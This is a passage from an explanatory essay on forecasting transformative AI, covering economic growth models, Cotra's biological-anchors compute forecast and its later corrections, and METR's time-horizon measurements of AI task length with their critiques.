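Roodman's curve and Hanson's modes both depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020) examined these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of them extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer used a well-known series in 1993 to argue that growth accelerates as population rises. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the series' figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological data fit steady acceleration slightly worse than a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

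In a comment under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this. Growth appears to be faster after the year 1 than before it, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for that year could remove the difference. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration. The most reliable figures, those after 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries, which a few separate exponential curves fit badly. Those curves also need more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them.

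Neither of them can settle the shape of growth before 1500 with such data, and Hanson agrees, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the figures for the early eras are poor. The forecast may depend less on this dispute than it seems to. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* argues that if growth came in separate jumps, the obvious question is whether there will be another. A sceptic who prefers jumps would have to explain why there won't be. Karnofsky admits that his case is somewhat weaker in this version. He is right, because a jump that has happened once or twice gives hardly any information about when the next one will come, whereas an acceleration would at least indicate a direction.

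### How AI could restart the acceleration

Economists have an explanation for why growth accelerated in the past that also explains why the acceleration stopped. A machine can be in only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same idea. If an economy doubles its workers, buildings and machines, its output doubles. If it also doubles the productivity it gets from its ideas, output quadruples. Roodman continues the example for another generation. With four times the output, the economy can invest four times as much, so its inputs and its productivity each rise from 2 units to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

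This loop works only if more output leads to more of every important input. For most of history it did, because more food let more people survive, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. More output still led to more machines and education, but no longer to more workers. Davidson thinks this break in the loop is the most likely reason growth settled at about 2%. The break also implies that growth will slow this century as the number of new researchers levels off, unless something replaces them.

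AI that can substitute for workers would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of it, including AI researchers who would produce more ideas. This argument is about what would happen after such AI exists, not when it will be built, so a person who thinks it is a century away can accept every step.

Ideas also become harder to find, which might prevent the loop from accelerating even with unlimited AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how strong this effect would have to be to prevent acceleration. They use an estimate from American data that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If doubling all workers and machines doubles output, doubling research effort as well multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth accelerates whenever this number is above 2.

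The same arithmetic applies to the present economy. Labour accounts for about 70% of production, so doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, and doubling research as well raises the multiple to only 2^0.62, or about 1.5. Investment alone therefore cannot keep such an economy growing at a constant rate. With AI workers, growth would accelerate if doubling the physical inputs multiplied output by more than 2^0.68, or about 1.6, because doubling research would make up the rest of the doubling.

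The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". If returns to investment are slightly below constant, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above, output rises to infinity. It argues that Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth almost automatically, by assuming that AI removes labour as a limit. The criticism is partly fair, because the models do assume this, and it is the hard part. But the range from 1.6 to 2 is much wider than a knife edge. Davidson makes the same complaint about the standard view, since nearly all models that explain growth from within need some number to be exactly right to produce steady 2% growth. Even with returns just below the threshold, growth could be very fast for many years before it slowed.

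Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require any new ideas at all. If an AI worker is cheap enough, an economy can grow at 30% a year just by building more of them. In their model the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that hardware with this capacity would have cost about $15,000 in 2023. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. So at 2023 prices the result depends on a number that neuroscientists know only very roughly, though Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware to become ten times cheaper in under a decade. The model leaves out the cost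 of robots. It also counts output that might merely keep a growing population of AI workers running, without making any person richer.

They conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are "about even". They report Davidson's tentative figure as 30%, conditional on someone developing sufficiently advanced AI. Their estimate includes the chance that such AI never arrives and his doesn't, so the difference between their views is considerably larger than the difference between the two figures. Both figures are judgements made after reading the models, and neither can be calculated from the equations.

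Governments could also stop AI from doing much of this work. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would gain too much by defecting. They cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both machines and workers abroad from the 1780s until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. A ban on large computing centres might be easier to enforce than Britain's bans were, at least while training AI needs so much hardware.

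### Slow tasks can hold back the whole economy

The most important counter-argument is that even if AI becomes extremely good at many things, the things it doesn't improve could limit growth. The economist William Baumol noticed that when some activities become much more productive, their products get cheap and people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. Growth then depends increasingly on the activities that haven't improved. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in 2018 and showed, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate.

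How much the slow activities matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one thing can replace another. At zero, the economy is like a recipe that needs flour and eggs in fixed proportions, and extra flour is useless. Below one, plenty of one thing only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose the economy has two equal halves and the elasticity is 0.5. If the halves produce a and b, total output is

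Y = 1 / (½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b)

When a and b are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first half of the economy ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes that half infinitely productive, the term with a disappears and Y = 2, so output only doubles. Spread over 20 years, that doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be an extraordinary boom but far below 30%.

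This example keeps everyone in their old jobs. If the first half no longer needs any workers or machines, they can all move to the second half and double what it produces, so output is four times as high as at the start. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such movement. When a share f of tasks cannot be automated and the elasticity is σ, output in their model rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 this is simply 1/f². A one-off gain counts as explosive growth only if it comes quickly enough, so the third column gives the longest period over which the gain would still average 30% a year:

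| Tasks AI cannot do | Output multiplied by | Longest period at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 years |
| 25% | 16 | 11 years |
| 10% | 100 | 18 years |

If the hundredfold gain took 50 years instead, growth would average a little under 10% a year. People would probably still call that transformative. So showing that 30% growth is unlikely doesn't show that AI won't match the Industrial Revolution.

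Studies of the American economy estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.45 to 0.87, so 0.5 is near the pessimistic end of that range. But those studies measured how firms substitute between workers and machines, while the model depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, and that elasticity may be much lower. The share of tasks that resist automation is even less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu say there is no good information about it and that nothing in the model rules out 25%. They also warn that assuming infinite productivity overstates the result. By their estimate, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

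Later work has made the case for slow growth more concrete. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2025), they fit a model to how automation has affected American productivity so far. Growth accelerates in their model, but so gradually that by 2040 output is only a few per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. This result depends on machines taking over tasks at something like the historical pace. Someone who expects AI to learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years rejects that assumption, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti about AI rather than economics.

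### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. This is one of the smallest estimates in the debate. He multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 15%.

The answer is very sensitive to each of the two inputs. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published findings into the same formula and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, ten times as much. The 4.6% is the input most likely to be out of date, because it relies on a study of what language models could do in 2023, combined with an estimate of how quickly firms would find it worthwhile to automate computer vision tasks.

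A more basic reply is that Acemoglu's estimate does not apply to an economy in which AI does most of the work. His formula is an approximation for small changes, and he left out the possibility that AI speeds up science. With that much automation, the remaining tasks, the movement of workers and the extra research would all matter. His figure is a reasonable warning against expecting a boom from the AI of 2024, but using it against a forecast for 2040 assumes that AI will still be able to do only about a twentieth of the work by then, which the forecasters dispute.

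## Forecasts built on computing power

Forecasting when AI could do far more than a twentieth of all work requires something measurable that is growing. The most influential choice has been computation. Developers train modern AI systems by running huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and systems trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, at about 10^23 operations.

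In that year Ajeya Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able to afford them. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she had in mind one trained model, with many copies running at once. Training one giant model is a brute-force approach, and researchers may find a cheaper one, so her date is best read as a loose upper limit.

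### Six comparisons with brains and evolution

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used it to estimate the number of operations. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. She therefore made six estimates, which she calls biological anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide:

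| What the estimate is based on | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

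The lifetime estimate starts from a brain performing about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 in all. That is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do (GPT-3 learned from about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading). She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since none of them had built transformative AI, and this raised the median to 10^28 operations.

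For evolution, she assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's that performs 10,000 operations a second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 operations.

Cotra relied most on the three network estimates. She supposed that a transformative model would perform 10^16 operations a second, ten times as many as a brain. The cost of training it is then

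operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

where the seconds measure experience at human speed. Larger models need more examples, and she extrapolated how many from existing systems. The seconds per example are harder to estimate. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, and it is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. For a model that answers customers' phone calls it might be a few seconds. For one that must learn to master new skills over many months, it could be a year.

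The short-horizon estimate has a median of 32 seconds. With about 3 × 10^13 examples, the formula gives 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or roughly 10^31. The medium horizon is about nine hours and the long one about a year, which give roughly 10^34 and 10^37. Cotra's medians for these two horizons, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38, come from full probability distributions instead of single values.

Cotra names the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. To illustrate this, she assumes in one calculation that a fixed share of the training examples teaches the quickest skills, the same share of the rest teaches the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades. Nobody in 2020 had good evidence for what that share should be, and the average horizon is 15 minutes if it is 80% but 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times longer, if it is 20%.

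The genome estimate keeps the long horizon but assumes the model has to learn only 750 megabytes, the amount of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted this estimate because, by the same logic, a model that learned new video games as well as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

### From operations to a date

The second half of the model projects how much computing power developers can afford. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP.

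The product of these three trends is called effective computation, the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use them. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, effective computation doubles 1.3 times a year, which is growth of about 2.5-fold. A run of 10^25 operations with algorithms ten times as efficient counts as 10^26.

A simplified version of the model then needs only one division:

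years = log₁₀(operations needed ÷ operations available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

The middle of Cotra's weighted distribution is close to the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34, which is 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3's 10^23. Growth of 2.5-fold a year covers 0.4 powers of ten annually, so closing the gap takes 29 years, until 2049. Cotra's full model, which includes faster growth before 2025 and limits later, gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

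If effective computation grows 5-fold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) instead of 2.5-fold, the forecast date moves from 2049 to 2036. Needing ten times as many operations would delay it by only two and a half years at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one.

### Davidson adds automated research

In Cotra's model, AI does not help build better AI. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) included this feedback. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

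Davidson's best guess is that this step requires 10,000 times as much effective computation. If effective computation grew 2.5-fold a year, the step would take ten years, but his model's median is three. The model predicts faster growth because companies invest more in AI as it becomes more useful, and AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. Each doubling of the effort put into software research also makes algorithms more than twice as efficient, so each improvement speeds up the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

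Alexander reports that the extension moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043 (he puts Cotra's median a year later than Epoch AI does). Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a similar estimate, a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. This agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts treat computation as the main driver of progress.

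### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026, Alexander reviewed the two models on Astral Codex Ten, and even 2043 seemed late to him. Recursive self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect, so it could not explain the error. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective computation had been growing 10.7-fold a year, because computation in the largest training runs was rising 3.6-fold annually and algorithms were becoming about 3 times as efficient.

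The largest mistake was about algorithmic efficiency, which both forecasters had expected to improve by about 30% a year when it was improving by about 200%. Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a transformative task would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark.

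Her adjustment accounts for less than a third of the error, because halving every 16 months is still only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because later research found measured progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2020, researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve.

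Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. In a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar quotes another of her warnings, that the hardware prices were the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but they turned out to be fairly accurate. Cotra corrected her forecast early, moving her median to 2040 in August 2022.

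Alexander considers both forecasters close on spending too, and says they also failed to account for companies training each model for longer. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, is less favourable to Davidson. His original settings had spending on training growing about 1.9-fold a year, compared with a measured 2.5-fold. The update puts total growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in his model. Both comparisons use Epoch AI's measurements, so they would share any error in them.

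Correcting the growth rates alone moves full automation of the economy in Davidson's central scenario from 2040 to late 2034. *Takeoff speeds update* also assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is much easier to dispute. This assumption reduces the computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. Together, the two changes move full automation to late 2028, and allowing for slower growth and other scenarios brings the average to 2030. The 2.5% is a judgement within a range of 1–10%, and *Takeoff speeds update* acknowledges that it is hard to ground in data. Its most aggressive scenario starts from 10% and predicts that AI will be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which is almost certainly wrong.

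### Whether the anchors were arbitrary

Most of the early criticism was about the anchors. Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected mainly to the report's "ecumenical" approach, as quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In Alexander's paraphrase, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, he says that people keep making such estimates, that they never work, and that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another one showing that AGI is 30 years away.

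Cotra's side replied, in the same paraphrase, that the method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years, so the date had not been receding. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He valued the method for putting bounds on the date, as reflected in the title of another of his posts, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

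The critics were right that the anchors were a weak basis for an exact number, since the highest median is 10^13 times the lowest. Cotra checked her framework by noting that it implied the AI of 2020 was somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She found this not obviously wrong, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would have contradicted it.

How much this matters depends on how fast computation grows. Here is the simplified calculation for every anchor, starting from 10^23 operations in 2020:

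| Anchor | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

Choosing a different anchor could move the date by 32 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, but by only 12 years at the measured rate. At the measured rate, every anchor gives a date before 2040. This helps explain how the forecast could be about two decades too late, as Alexander believes, even if its anchors were reasonable.

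*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, rightly focused on her estimates of prices, algorithms and spending. It disagreed with those estimates and pointed out that she had spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on these other factors.

Yudkowsky can also claim some credit. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, records that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But his prediction that the method would keep giving an answer of "30 years" has not come true so far, since the same kind of calculation with measured growth rates gives dates around 2030.

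Nobody can judge the anchors themselves yet, because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI will need. But o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, is evidence against the lowest one, the lifetime anchor. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that o1 used the equivalent of 10^27 operations with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2022, this is about 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms, which matches the lifetime anchor, yet o1 didn't transform the world. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%. Alexander thinks the other anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but he calls that a subjective impression.

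A newer objection may be more serious. Cotra estimated how much worse AI systems are than brains by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a commenter named David Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore very weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. This matters because 20 years of algorithmic progress amounts to about two powers of ten at the rate Cotra assumed, but more than nine at the measured rate. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

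### How long computation can keep growing

The early dates in the table assume that growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, but it cannot stay that fast for long. Spending on training has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. *Takeoff speeds update* projects that the present pace can last only until around 2030. To sustain it after that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers.

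Cotra limits spending on a single training run to 1% of the largest country's GDP, which is about $300 billion for the United States today. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 for an estimated $400 million, and if costs grow 2.5-fold a year, a training run would reach the limit around 2032. OpenAI spent $7 billion on all its computing in 2024, so it could in principle have spent 17 times as much on one model without a larger budget. That increase equals about three years of growth, but it would have left no computing for experiments or customers.

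Money was already a visible constraint by January 2026. Epoch AI (2026) reported that AI companies' combined yearly revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars and that single data centres cost comparable amounts. Companies can keep building at that price as long as revenue grows quickly or investors expect it to.

Physical limits come at roughly the same time. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that energy limits a single training run to about 10^29 operations, chip production and training data each limit it to about 10^30, and delays in moving data around a data centre limit it to about 10^31. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 3 × 10^25. If the computation used in the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year from that level, it will reach the energy limit in late 2028, the chip and training data limits in early 2030, and the limit from delays in late 2031. These limits are rough, but a threefold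 error in one would move its date by only about nine months.

Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner, from 2027. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that in early 2025 companies including OpenAI and Anthropic did not think they could keep up the pace of growth in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That doesn't show that growth in total computation has slowed. Algorithms can also keep improving when budgets stop growing, and Epoch AI estimates in the same review that new techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year.

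The forecast date depends heavily on when growth in effective computation slows. If growth drops from 10.7-fold to Cotra's 2.5-fold in 2030, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of 2033, only two years later than with no slowdown. If the drop comes in 2027, the date is 2038. The evolution anchor gives 2049 for the 2030 slowdown and 2054 for the 2027 one. A sceptic can therefore accept every measurement up to 2025 and still expect transformative AI after 2050, but only by assuming both an early slowdown and a computation requirement near the top of Cotra's range.

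## What follows from extrapolating measured capabilities

Another way to forecast transformative AI is to measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend. This avoids guessing how much computing power a transformative system needs, which is necessary in any forecast based on that input. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

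### How METR measures a time horizon

AI systems soon get top marks on any one test, and their scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with their old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote complex programs in 2025. METR therefore combined several tests and rated every task by how long it takes a human expert. The original tasks ranged from 66 snippets of software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

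People with the relevant skills first do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, and a program marks the results. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

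Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and h and k are the numbers that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger k, the success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may take much less time or more.

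The other figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and, for the last row, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
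| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The latest figures are very uncertain. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people at least 16 hours. One more success or failure among those five can change the estimate a lot, so METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

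METR's choice of tasks affects the trend too. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach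 what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### How far the trend holds up when others recalculate it

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

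A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of early 2024 were in that range, so a doubling time measured from 2024 includes some of this easier progress. But o1 was already past that range by the end of that year, and the horizon still rose about sevenfold between then and November 2025.

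### From 16 hours to a work-year

A person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 means multiplying by 125, which takes almost exactly seven doublings. The date depends on which part of METR's record one extends from March 2026:

| Doubling time | Basis | When the horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | April 2030 |
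| 4 months | Several estimates of the recent pace | July 2028 |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, larger suite | November 2027 |

Halfway to the July 2028 date, in May 2027, the horizon would still be only about 180 hours, or a month of work.

The uncertain starting point matters less than the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, the bottom of METR's interval for Mythos Preview (8.5 hours) gives October 2028, and the top (55 hours) gives December 2027. The dates could come sooner if the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. AI that speeds up its own development could have this effect, and METR's study of Anthropic, described in Mother Jones, suggests that it has begun to.

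An AI system with a work-year horizon would complete about half of the self-contained software projects that take a skilled person a year and whose results a program can check. That would be very useful because a company could run ten attempts at once and keep any that passed the tests, though attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same places. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher soon would consider a work-year horizon a large part of the way there.

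A system with a one-year time horizon on METR's tests would not necessarily be able to hold a job for a year. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR's first paper predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, but only if its results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts complained that many readers took this as a forecast of AGI in five years.

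### A broader index and some saturated tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates, as a rule of thumb, that the 80% time horizon has doubled with every five-point rise. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

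This agrees well with the four-month estimate, but the rule of thumb comes from the same models that METR tested, so the index is not an independent check on the doubling time. The measurements also share a bias towards certain subjects. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes reinforcement learning easier, and AI companies have targeted them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth test, which models took without external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be confident of detecting one.

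Scores on individual benchmarks can rise even more abruptly. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI systems fix real problems in open-source software. According to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year to the end of 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers.

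FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. The best systems went from solving about 10% of them to about 25% during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On the hardest tier the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch AI declared it saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

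These results refute any forecast that the tests would stay out of reach for a decade. They are less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody knows how many percentage points on a mathematics test correspond to a given effect on the world. Time horizons appeal to forecasters because hours of work are easier to interpret than test scores.

### Success half the time

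Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus object that a model that succeeds 50% of the time is not reliable. The time horizon is much shorter when 80% success is required, and for Mythos Preview it was about 4 hours. Even 80% is poor for work done in sequence, because a project of ten such tasks that must all succeed would be completed only 11% of the time.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50%, though, delays the work-year milestone by only eight months if both horizons double every four months. The 80% horizon, at four hours, is two doublings behind the 50% horizon of 16, so it would reach 2,000 hours in March 2029 instead of July 2028. Witkin, whose essay *Against the METR graph* is very critical, accepts that the 80% figures have improved at a similar rate. But the two horizons don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon was about the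 same as that of older models.

Many jobs need a success rate of 99% or better, which METR's method cannot measure. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but this mostly shows how unreliable the curve is so far from its middle. A direct measurement would need hundreds of varied tasks of each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

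How much reliability matters depends on how easily the user can catch failures. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard a failed attempt with little loss. Someone who asks an AI for legal advice may not discover a failure until it is too late to correct it.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. It rated them for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16, and those in its two harder sets averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which notes that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents to work with, set few limits on resources and carry little penalty for mistakes. He adds that the people who supplied the human times were a small and unrepresentative group. METR found fairly similar results for its tidier and messier tasks, but none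 of them were very messy, so this is weak evidence about research papers.

In November 2026 Naam compared the benchmark figures with data from inside AI companies. By his reading, AI agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. He estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The METR-style 80% horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth.

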